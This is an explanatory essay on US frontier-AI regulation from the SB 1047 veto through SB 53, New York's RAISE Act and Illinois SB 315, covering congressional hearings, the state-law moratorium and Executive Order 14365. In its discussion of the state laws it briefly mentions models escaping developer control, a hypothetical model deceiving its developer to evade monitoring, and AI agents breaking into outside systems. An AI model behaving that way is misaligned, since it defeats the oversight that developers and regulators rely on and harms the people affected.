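Newsom's claim about the public's sense of security needs evidence, and he offered none. Suppose, using invented numbers, that large models create a 2% risk of catastrophe and small ones a 1% risk, and that the bill would halve the risk from large models. The total risk would fall from 3% to 2%, so the bill would do more harm than good only if complacency more than doubled the risk from small models. Complacent legislators might also have put off a broader law, but California's legislators evidently did not stop after passing one AI bill, since Newsom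 had signed more than a dozen in the previous 30 days.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. IBM had similarly urged the Senate in 2023 to regulate uses of AI. But SB 1047 placed its duties on the developer of each model, so a bakery that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under it. The developer could not have limited its tests to writing emails, since the same model might also answer questions about pathogens.

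These two complaints would be hard to satisfy together, because extending the bill to small models would cover many of the small developers whose innovation Newsom wanted to protect.

Newsom's better argument was that rules should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Nobody could show how much SB 1047 would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. But companies held most of the relevant evidence, and the bill's test records, audits and incident reports would have given the state some of it. Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53.

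### What former insiders told the Senate

On September 17, 2024, twelve days before the veto, four people who had worked inside AI companies testified under oath to the Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley. Helen Toner had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI working on ways to understand and control AI systems before resigning that February. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, worked at Hugging Face but testified in a personal capacity. David Evan Harris had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

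All four had some reason to be critical of the companies, and no current executive was there to contradict them. But they had seen the companies' work firsthand, and Hawley pointed out that they had less money at stake than the executives who had testified earlier.

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) said that some companies fit safety work around their launch dates when they should have set the dates based on safety. She cited press reports that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. She also cited reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event, and that people inside the company had raised concerns about whether it had kept its safety commitments.

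Hawley then read out Altman's 2023 testimony that OpenAI conducted extensive testing and brought in outside experts before releasing a system, and asked whether it was accurate. According to the hearing transcript, Toner said that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but that the description left open how much testing was enough and who decided. Her answer shows why it is hard to catch a company breaking a vague promise. OpenAI could do everything Altman had described and still give its safety team only two weeks before a launch.

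Mitchell and Harris said that an employee who prevents a scandal has nothing to show for it, because the scandal never happens. Mitchell said that people who worked on safety and ethics were therefore promoted more slowly and were less likely to become leaders who could change the company.

Saunders (2024) made the most serious claim about security. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, he said that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had done so. An outside audit of the kind SB 1047 required would have had a good chance of finding such a weakness, but customers had no way to know about it.

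### Secrecy agreements and whistleblowing

Saunders also told the senators that OpenAI had given every departing employee an agreement not to criticize the company. Anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and those who signed could not tell anyone about it. Former employees had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. In August 2024, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman that such agreements might be stopping employees from speaking to regulators (Grassley 2024). OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had removed the non-disparagement terms, according to DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI’s safety and governance after whistleblower claims*.

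Even with those terms removed, an employee who reported that a company had released an AI model after too little testing might have had no legal protection. Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report illegal activity, and such a release was mostly legal. Saunders and other current and former employees had made this argument in a public letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to set up anonymous channels to their boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

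SB 1047 would have addressed much of this. Employees and contractors could have reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, even if their employer had broken no law and the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply. The company could not have retaliated or enforced a contract to silence them. It would also have had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give the person who complained monthly updates. The bill did not protect employees who went to the press. This limit protected trade secrets but gave employees less freedom than the letter sought. LAist found that the large technology companies had said little about these provisions, even in long letters opposing the bill. A legislature that wanted to begin with the least disputed measure could reasonably have chosen these protections.

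### Whether rules would slow innovation

The witnesses wanted somewhat different laws. Toner asked for mandatory transparency, research on measuring AI risks, independent audits, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and clearer liability. She suggested that a federal authority could license auditors, but she did not propose licenses for models. Saunders wanted outside testing before and after release and an independent oversight body. Mitchell emphasized research on how training data affects a model's behavior, along with required documentation. Harris went furthest, asking for licensing, liability and hard-to-remove marks in AI-generated content. He also opposed any exemption for open models, because developers can never recall them after release.

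When Blumenthal asked whether such rules would hold back innovation or help China, Toner said that people used this argument against every kind of regulation, though kinds of regulation differ greatly. She said that rules making banks pay for credit card fraud had led them to invent better security, and that the public would buy more AI if they trusted it. She thought China was far from overtaking the United States because it regulated its AI companies heavily, had economic problems, and had limited access to advanced chips. Saunders argued that a major accident would damage the industry more than regulation would, as Chernobyl had damaged nuclear power, and that the United States would lose its lead if a foreign government stole its models.

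These are good reasons to think some rules could help innovation, but they do not support Toner's stronger claim that her six measures would "in no way impede" it, because audits and reports take time and money. The studies of Europe's privacy law suggest that such costs can be large when a rule covers companies of every size.

Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, cited statements in favor of regulation from ten chief executives. Most were too general to commit anyone to a particular law. Harris also warned that lobbyists often persuaded California legislators at the last minute to change "shall" to "may," turning requirements into suggestions. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is more consistent with that warning than with Altman's 2023 request for regulation, although a company can want a law and still sincerely dislike a particular bill.

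Mitchell's answer was the most useful for drafting a law. She said government should require developers to show that they meet goals such as privacy or security, and let them choose the methods. Researchers had learned to guarantee some kinds of privacy mathematically once they had a clear goal. A rule about methods could backfire. For instance, if the law forbade an AI system to infer people's gender, its developer might be unable to check whether the system discriminated against women.

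## 2025: Congress turns to the costs of regulation

Sam Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race." Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, and the committee mainly wanted to know what might slow American AI companies down. Altman appeared with Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. All four companies profit when AI spreads, and no independent researcher or critic of the industry testified.

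The chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, opened with a choice between "entrepreneurial freedom" and the "command and control policies of Europe," according to the transcript by Lima-Strong (2025) for Tech Policy Press. He said Congress had regulated the internet lightly in the 1990s and America came to dominate it, while Europe regulated heavily and fell behind. The two economies were about the same size in 1993, but by 2025 the American one was more than 50% larger. Firms in the European Union received only 6% of global funding for AI start-ups.

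These figures show a real gap but not its cause. Cruz himself credited the growth to technology and to shale oil and gas, and shale had nothing to do with internet rules. He also misdescribed two precedents. The moratorium on internet taxes that Congress passed in 1998 originally lasted three years, not ten as he said, though Congress kept renewing it. It covered only certain taxes, so states could still pass other laws about online business. California's SB 1047, which he said had been "overwhelmingly defeated," passed both houses of the legislature by wide margins before Governor Newsom vetoed it. Cruz compared the bill to a motor vehicle department for AI models, but it did not require anyone to get permission to release a model.

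### What Altman changed his mind about

Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to copy Europe with a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." In 2023 he had asked the Senate for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities." Such a license is a form of prior approval, so he had reversed his position on his main request.

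Cruz's wording made it easy to say no, since few people favor a heavy-handed process. Altman could have rejected Europe's approach and still supported a narrow license for the most powerful models. He did not mention that possibility during the hearing.

| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | A new agency should license the most capable systems | Prior approval of the kind Cruz described would be "disastrous" |
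| Safety standards | Models should have to pass set tests before release | The industry should work out standards first, and government could then adopt them |
| Outside checks | Independent experts should audit compliance | Outside testers are a "critical part" of OpenAI's process; he welcomed voluntary evaluations |
| Need for some regulation | Yes | Yes, provided that it is light and federal |
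| Competition with China | Regulation could slow American companies | America leads, but "not a huge amount of time" |

Altman explained the change when Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough. He said it was not and that some policy was good, but "as I've learned more about how the world works," he had become more afraid that it would go too far, though he did not say what he had learned. OpenAI also had far more to lose from a delay than in 2023, because ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users and the company was building data centers as part of a $500 billion project. The politics had changed as well, and a company that wanted help with permits and electricity had good reason to agree with Cruz. The transcript does not show how much each of these factors mattered.

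Altman's one concrete example of overregulation was that OpenAI often launched products later in Europe. Announcing a great new feature "not available in the EU" had become an in-joke at the company. Such delays hurt users. But the EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get government permission before release, and its duties for those models took effect only in August 2025. The delays must therefore have come mostly from other laws, such as privacy laws, or from the company's own caution.

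Altman still called for care with AI. He told Senator John Fetterman that AI tools would help create later versions of themselves, and that people should approach this with "humility and some caution." He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on the level of risk. In 2023, however, he had paired his concern about risk with a proposal specific enough for a senator to turn into a bill. In 2025 he endorsed "sensible regulation that does not slow us down," a position a company can hold while opposing almost any bill.

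### Smith, standards and the senators who wanted more

Smith had moved in the same direction, though less far. He had supported licenses for advanced models in September 2023, but now he warned against pre-approval requirements, "including at state levels." He also told Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that America could not influence other countries' rules by doing nothing. The United States had never passed a general privacy law, so most sizable American companies followed Europe's, because running one system was cheaper. At the end of the hearing, Smith suggested that the federal government take the lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews," but he did not say whether a review could stop a release.

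John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked how Microsoft checked its own AI products. Smith said that Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that decided whether a model was safe to deploy, and that Microsoft had a second board for its applications. Helen Toner had told the Senate in 2024 of press reports that Microsoft released GPT-4 to users in India without the joint board's approval, but nobody asked Smith about that release.

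The sharpest disagreement was over standards. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked all four witnesses whether NIST, the federal measurement agency, needed to set them. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Cruz said that "standards" is often a code word for regulations.

Cantwell and Altman were partly talking about different things. Cantwell's examples were internet protocols, which let different companies' computers communicate. Companies usually develop such standards without being told to, because incompatible products are hard to sell. They have less reason to agree on a test for whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, since customers gain little from the test and a company might fail it. Altman's preference for letting the industry go first is therefore reasonable for compatibility standards but less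 so for safety tests.

The Democrats who objected to Cruz's position mostly asked for modest measures. Schatz said nobody on his side wanted European-style pre-approval, and he proposed labels on AI-generated content. Hickenlooper wanted independent evaluations, which companies could undertake voluntarily. Ben Ray Luján had a bipartisan bill to improve the government's ability to test AI. Ed Markey went further and wanted a law that would make companies find and remove bias before deploying an algorithm, and hold them responsible for the harm if they did not. Some Republicans also wanted rules. Bernie Moreno of Ohio said Congress must not repeat its failure to protect children from social media, and John Thune, the Republican leader, had worked with Klobuchar on rules for the riskiest civilian uses.

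No senator at the hearing argued for the licensing agency that Blumenthal and Hawley had outlined in 2023.

### Harms that have not happened

In September 2025, witnesses at two hearings made a fuller case for restraint. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, testified on September 10 about the administration's July AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies. The Senate Commerce Committee published the official record as *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). On September 18, a House Judiciary subcommittee heard from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

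Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, says that Congress could consider transparency requirements and tailored liability rules. He would have NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee the safety of frontier models, with more money and authority if necessary. He objects to regulation imposed before any harm has occurred, especially by the states.

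He began by arguing that such regulation treats developers as guilty of "some theoretical future crime." He said that Europe regulates before trying things, while America tries them first. A rule imposes costs immediately, but its benefit depends on a forecast being right. For example, Dario Amodei's 2023 warning about biological weapons was still unproven in September 2025, and Anthropic had turned on its safeguards against them only because it could not rule out the danger.

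Thierer's evidence, though, was mostly economic. He cited Europe's weak technology industry and America's strong one, but did not examine the research on biological weapons or cyberattacks. Trying things first works well when people can correct their mistakes. If an online shop fails, its customers go elsewhere, but a developer cannot take back an open model that turns out to help people make pathogens.

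Senators also pointed to harms that were already happening. Markey said in May that biased algorithms were making Black and Latino families less likely to get a mortgage. Klobuchar described sexual images, some of them made with AI, that people used to humiliate or blackmail teenagers, and said there had been more than 20 suicides in one year. In September she said a fake video of her had drawn more than a million views on X, which refused to act. These cases support rules about discrimination and fake images, but they are not evidence that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe, so a senator who wants safety tests for such models needs a separate argument.

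When Hickenlooper asked how advanced the science of evaluating AI models was, Kratsios said it was "certainly not advanced enough," and that researchers should work out how to evaluate a model before deciding what to evaluate it for. That is a good objection to a law that would ban any model that failed a particular test. But without a reliable way to measure the danger, nobody can be confident that it is small. Perhaps unintentionally, Kratsios also strengthened the case for making developers report what they find. For cyberattacks, the argument that the harm was theoretical became much weaker in 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of outside organizations.

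### What existing law covers

One argument against new AI laws was that existing laws already cover the same conduct, such as fraud. Cruz told the September hearing that "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI," and that judges were already applying the laws on negligence, copyright and consumer protection. Thierer quoted the Massachusetts attorney general, who had advised in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, discrimination and data security laws applied to AI as they would to anything else. Kratsios added that federal agencies already knew their own fields, so the Food and Drug Administration could write rules for AI that diagnoses disease and the Department of Transportation could write them for self-driving cars.

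This argument is convincing for many everyday uses. A bank that discriminates against Black applicants breaks the law whether a loan officer or an algorithm makes the decision. The Massachusetts advice is especially good evidence because it came from an official who enforces the law.

The argument is weaker for general-purpose models. A model that can draft a letter, write code and answer questions about viruses does not fall within any one agency's field, and Kratsios opposed a single AI law that would cover all its uses. Existing law also applies mainly after someone has been hurt. Former OpenAI employees had pointed out in 2024 that releasing a model after too little testing was mostly legal.

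The Take It Down Act, which Cruz and Klobuchar wrote, became law in May 2025. It requires platforms to remove, within 48 hours, sexual images published without the subject's consent, including fakes made with AI. Congress had found a gap in protection, because victims often could not get platforms to act. Most people who wanted light regulation supported this narrow rule for a known harm. The law's example suggests that lawmakers should ask, for each harm, whether anyone already has the duty and the power to prevent it.

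### Who can afford to comply

Thierer warned that complicated rules would hurt the small companies he calls "Little Tech." He quoted the observation that "paperwork favors the powerful," who have the resources to get through it. Kratsios made a similar argument about differing state laws, which he thought strengthened large companies with "armies of lawyers." Neither estimated the cost. The best measurements come from studies of Europe's privacy law, which found that investment in young European companies fell relative to investment in young American ones after the law took effect.

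Thierer's best American example was Colorado, which passed a law in 2024 on AI used for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. The Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed it but warned that it would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI." Legislators later delayed the law. Doubts from both the governor and the legislature gave opponents a strong case that it was badly drafted.

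Colorado's law covered both developers and the businesses that used their systems, so it could burden a company that had never trained a model. A frontier law that covers only models that are very expensive to train, as SB 1047 would have, avoids most of this burden, though how much it avoids depends on how legislators choose the cutoff and whether they later lower it.

Altman and Smith wanted Congress to replace state rules with a light federal one, probably because complicated rules can cost large companies money even when they hurt smaller rivals more. Their support for a light federal rule therefore doesn't prove that it would be fair to start-ups, just as Altman's support for licensing in 2023 didn't prove that licensing would be.

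### A thousand bills and about a hundred laws

According to Thierer, states had more than 1,000 AI bills pending in 2025, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Altman told the Senate in May that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. Intrator, whose company had more than 30 data centers in 15 states, worried that a state's laws could prevent the company from making full use of its investment there.

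Most bills die, so there are far fewer new rules than bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that states adopted or enacted in 2025, roughly a tenth of Thierer's figure. Many had little to do with how companies build models. Michigan, for example, made it a crime to use AI for sexual exploitation. Montana passed a "right to compute" law, which Thierer praised for protecting people's access to computing.

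Very few concerned frontier safety. When Thierer testified, no state had a law in force that dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models. California's legislature had passed SB 53 and New York's had passed the RAISE Act, but the governors did not sign them until later that year.

| What is counted | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI bills pending in the states | More than 1,000 |
| AI measures that states adopted or enacted | About 100 |
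| Laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models | 2, both signed after Thierer testified |

Even a few laws can conflict. Thierer pointed out that bills defined "high risk," "consequential decision" and even "artificial intelligence" differently. If two states use different definitions, a company may have to classify the same product twice, keep two sets of records and pay lawyers to explain the difference. Concern about such a patchwork extended beyond Republicans and the industry to three Democratic governors: Polis, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York.

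Thierer also complained that one or two large states would set the rules for everyone. This is in tension with his first complaint. If every company follows California's rules because they are the strictest, each has one set to learn, and the patchwork adds little expense. The problem is then that Californians have made a decision for Texans, who could not vote on it. Both problems arise together only if the large states contradict each other, or if smaller states add requirements that California's rules do not satisfy.

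Thierer's argument for federal control is strongest for frontier models. A developer offers the same model in every state, and a catastrophe would not be confined to one state. Federal officials also have classified intelligence that state officials lack. He cited aviation, railroads and medical devices as fields where Congress had already overridden state rules. But those fields had federal safety regulators. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices before anyone can sell them, and nobody was proposing that for AI. The precedents therefore support replacing state rules with federal ones more than they support removing state rules without replacing them.

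Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, explained to Kratsios why states had acted. Musicians and writers in her state feared that AI companies would copy their work, and she said that Congress had "proven incapable" of passing a law to protect it. She had also spent 13 years trying to get a national online privacy law. Hickenlooper thought Congress should learn from the states and write a national law with risk assessments, disclosure and privacy protections. Kratsios replied that a single broad AI law would lead to Europe's problems. If Congress followed his advice on both state and federal law, it would override state AI laws and leave general-purpose models without a comparable federal law.

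### A lead of about six months

Cruz called the competition with China a race that America had to win, and no witness disagreed. In May, Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming put the American lead at about six months, and Eric Schmitt of Missouri said China was two to six months behind in language models. With a lead that short, even a modest delay could matter. Su said China was catching up in chips as well, because engineers who cannot get the best hardware find other ways to do things.

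The effect on America's lead would depend on what a rule delayed. Suppose America is six months ahead and a law requires a one-month review before each release. If developers keep training the next model during the review, the lead in released products falls to five months and stays there. If they have to stop training, they lose a month with every model, and six models would use up the lead. So a rule that requires reports or tests alongside normal work threatens the lead much less than one that halts development. Even a review that lets training continue does some harm, because the company loses a month of customer feedback.

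There was little evidence that safety rules had helped China so far. Kratsios said America had a comfortable lead in 2020 and that the gap had narrowed significantly by 2024. But America had no federal rules specific to frontier models for most of that period, and Biden's reporting requirement began only in late 2023, so regulation of frontier AI can't explain most of the narrowing.

The constraints the May witnesses named were mainly electricity, permits, chips and skilled workers. Asked for five words on what he needed from government, Smith began with "more electricians." He said Microsoft could usually get state and local permits in six to nine months, while a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months. That is good evidence for permitting reform. Congress could speed up permits without changing anything about AI safety.

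Smith also thought that the race would depend less on who had the best model than on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. About 78% of people live outside the United States and China, and he said that American companies needed their trust. If so, some safety rules could help American companies sell abroad. This is plausible, but Smith gave no evidence that foreign buyers choose an AI system because of the laws in its home country. The stronger argument for safety rules is that a careless company can lose the lead by itself. William Saunders had testified in 2024 that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen its best models, and a model stolen for China would erase the advantage that light regulation was supposed to protect.

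Cruz also asked the witnesses how big a deal DeepSeek was. The Chinese company had only about 200 employees, but its open model had startled investors that January. Altman called it "not a huge deal," while Su and Smith considered it somewhat important. Their answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that a few months of delay would decide the race, but they also show that a small foreign team could come close.

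### The ten-year moratorium

At the end of the May hearing, Cruz asked the witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI laws, or some other form of federal preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a ten-year learning period meant but that one light federal approach "sounds great to me." The others also favored a federal approach, though Smith said that many details remained.

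That month, House Republicans put the idea into a large tax and spending bill. The ten-year moratorium would have barred states from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with an exception for laws that treated AI like any other technology. The House passed the bill on May 22.

ChatGPT had been public for two and a half years, so the ban would have lasted four times as long. The ban also contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. A state could still have prosecuted someone who used AI to commit fraud, but it could not have required a frontier developer to publish a safety framework, even if the danger had become obvious in the ban's second year.

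In the Senate, Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband, partly because Senate rules limit such bills to budget matters. States that wanted the money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already objected to the House version. Blackburn, whose state had a law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices, negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses. But the exemptions did not cover laws that placed an undue burden on AI, and she soon withdrew her support.

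On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to remove the provision once it was clearly going to fail, and he kept trying to limit state laws. The vote is much better evidence that senators would not block state action for years without federal rules to replace it. Thierer seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In September he said Congress could try the moratorium again, or preempt specific kinds of state law while considering light federal rules.

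### Cruz's sandbox

At the September 10 hearing, Cruz announced a bill, the Sandbox Act. A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under relaxed rules while officials watch the results. Cruz told the Senate Commerce Committee that under the bill, a company that builds or uses AI could identify a federal rule that stood in its way and ask for a waiver or a change. The government could grant the waiver for two years under a written agreement making the company responsible for reducing risks to health and consumers.

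Kratsios supported the idea with an example from his own work during Trump's first term, a pilot program that let companies fly drones in ways existing rules did not allow. The flights gave regulators the data they needed for a new rule on drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. This is a good argument for sandboxes in cases where an old rule blocks a new product and officials do not yet know what rule should replace it. A hospital might use a sandbox to test an AI that reads scans.

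A sandbox would do much less to resolve the dispute over frontier models, because there were hardly any federal rules about them to waive, and it would not have affected state laws. Its main risk is favoritism. An official who can excuse one company from a rule that binds its competitors has the same kind of leverage as one who can withhold a license, so people who distrust licensing should also worry about waivers.

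It was also unclear who would decide. Cruz wanted to put the program in Kratsios's office. Cantwell asked Kratsios whether an "AI Czar" would simply say yes or no, and he said the decisions belonged with the agencies. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat from Delaware, which had started its own AI sandbox, doubted that a federal sandbox belonged in Kratsios's office, if the country needed one at all.

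### Executive Order 14365 and the March 2026 framework

After the Senate vote, the administration looked for ways to discourage state laws without Congress. The AI Action Plan recommended that federal agencies withhold AI-related money from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones. When Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked Kratsios who would decide which laws were prudent, Kratsios said agency heads would. Peters then asked whether Michigan would lose money because of its laws against sexual exploitation and deceptive political videos. Kratsios would not rule it out, saying he did not control the agencies' budgets.

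Peters had identified a form of overreach that critics of regulation usually warn about. A state that does not know which laws will cost it money may avoid passing any, and an official who is free to decide which laws those are can punish a state for its politics. The administration could have reduced these risks by listing the kinds of law it objected to.

President Trump went further on December 11, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband funding. The order also asked two independent agencies, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, to consider steps that might override state requirements. In September, Thierer had suggested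 that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could look into state AI laws that harmed competition.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade judges that a state law conflicted with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress had passed no general AI statute. Thierer pointed to court decisions against state laws whose costs to interstate commerce clearly exceed their local benefits. That argument is hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The threat of losing federal money probably put more pressure on states than the threat of lawsuits, at least on states that depended on that money.

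Given these limits, the order also asked the president's advisers to propose a federal law that would leave room for state laws on child safety, data centers and the state governments' own use of AI. The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that imposed undue burdens and to stop states from regulating AI development, while letting states keep their general laws against fraud and other harms. It also advised Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than create a new federal body to write AI rules.

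This proposal was more defensible than the ten-year moratorium because it distinguished between building a model and using one, and left states more power over use. But the federal government had the least to replace state law with when it came to developing frontier models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models under voluntary agreements and could not compel developers to take part.

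## September 2025 to September 2026: company promises written into law

Scott Wiener's second frontier AI bill, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The Hill's *Newsom signs new AI rules* describes SB 1047 as much stricter.

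SB 53 mostly requires what careful companies were already doing. In findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature said that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient." So the law makes every large developer publish a framework and follow it. It does not require permission to train or release a model, and it omits SB 1047's yearly audit, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

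New York and Illinois followed California, though New York ended up with a weaker law than its legislature first passed. The RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to change it, and on March 27, 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the original text with one that largely copies California's. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this law goes further than the other two by requiring an outside audit.

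### Three laws with the same core

The table draws on the text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Same, except universities doing research | Same as California |
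| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus the audit report with redactions |
| What they must file with the state | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every two years | Same as New York, but the statement is yearly |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
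| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees who work on the most serious risks | None in the act | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

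All three laws address catastrophic risk and define it in the same words. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion in property. It must also happen in one of three ways: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring software and sexual deepfakes fall outside this definition, so the laws do not address the everyday harms that many senators raised in 2025.

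New York and Illinois require large developers to register, which gives officials much less leverage than the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners and whom officials should call, and neither law lets officials reject it because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes.

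### A developer under SB 53

Suppose a San Francisco company called Larkspur had revenue of $2 billion last year and has just trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so Larkspur cannot avoid the law by splitting the work into stages. Its revenue makes it a "large frontier developer."

Larkspur must first publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law does not set any thresholds or a minimum standard for safeguards. Larkspur could decide that a model becomes dangerous when it helps a biology graduate make a pathogen, or only when it can guide someone with no training through every step.

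When Larkspur releases the model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It can publish the report on the day of release, which gives officials no time to study it first. The rule would still have changed some past behavior, such as Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had called that release experimental, but SB 53 exempts a release only if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company would struggle to claim that about a product the public was using for ordinary work.

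Suppose Larkspur's tests show that the model has crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons. The framework requires a filter on dangerous questions, but the filter isn't ready, and a month's delay would cost $50 million in profit. If Larkspur releases the model anyway, it violates its framework and therefore the law. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which Larkspur takes in every four and a half hours. If the company considered only the lost profit and one such penalty, it would release the model. Possible damage to its reputation and the risk that victims would use the violation against it in court are probably stronger deterrents than the fine.

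The law also lets Larkspur change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On the text alone, the company could raise the threshold one day, release the model the next and explain the change a few weeks later. It could not mislead the public in the meantime about whether it was following its framework, since false statements are a separate violation. Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, and the law does not forbid a company from weakening its commitments in this way.

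After the release, Larkspur must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, which the law defines narrowly. If the model deceives Larkspur to get around monitoring during ordinary use, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, Larkspur has 15 days to report it. Larkspur might not have to report an AI agent that broke into another company's computers, unless the agent had deceived Larkspur in this way or the harm reached the level of a catastrophe. Larkspur has to report a foreign government's theft of the model only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. SB 1047 would have required a report of the theft itself within 72 hours.

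This gap is strange because reporting is meant to warn officials before people get hurt. A theft of the kind William Saunders warned the Senate about would be among the most useful things for a government to know about, but it would cause no immediate injuries.

The state may also learn about problems from Larkspur's staff. If an employee who assesses or manages the most serious risks reports a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, the company can't punish them or enforce a contract that forbids the report. It must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, give monthly updates to the person who complained, and show the complaints to its directors every quarter. These special protections in SB 53 cover only safety staff, while SB 1047 would have protected all employees and contractors. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report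 violations of SB 53, but not an engineer in another department who reports a danger that breaks no law.

SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services inspect Larkspur, order more tests or stop a release. Larkspur still decides which dangers to test for, how strict to be, whether to use outside testers and when to launch. The state gets a written record of those decisions and can punish the company if the record is false.

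If Larkspur's revenue had been $400 million, the law would require much less of it. It would still have to report incidents, but its report on the model could be limited to basics such as the release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. It would not face the law's penalties, which apply only to large developers. A company that had raised $10 billion from investors and sold almost nothing would be treated just as leniently, even if its model were the most capable in the world. In its findings, the legislature concedes that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law. Newsom had objected to the same weakness in SB 1047, but he accepted it a year later in a milder bill.

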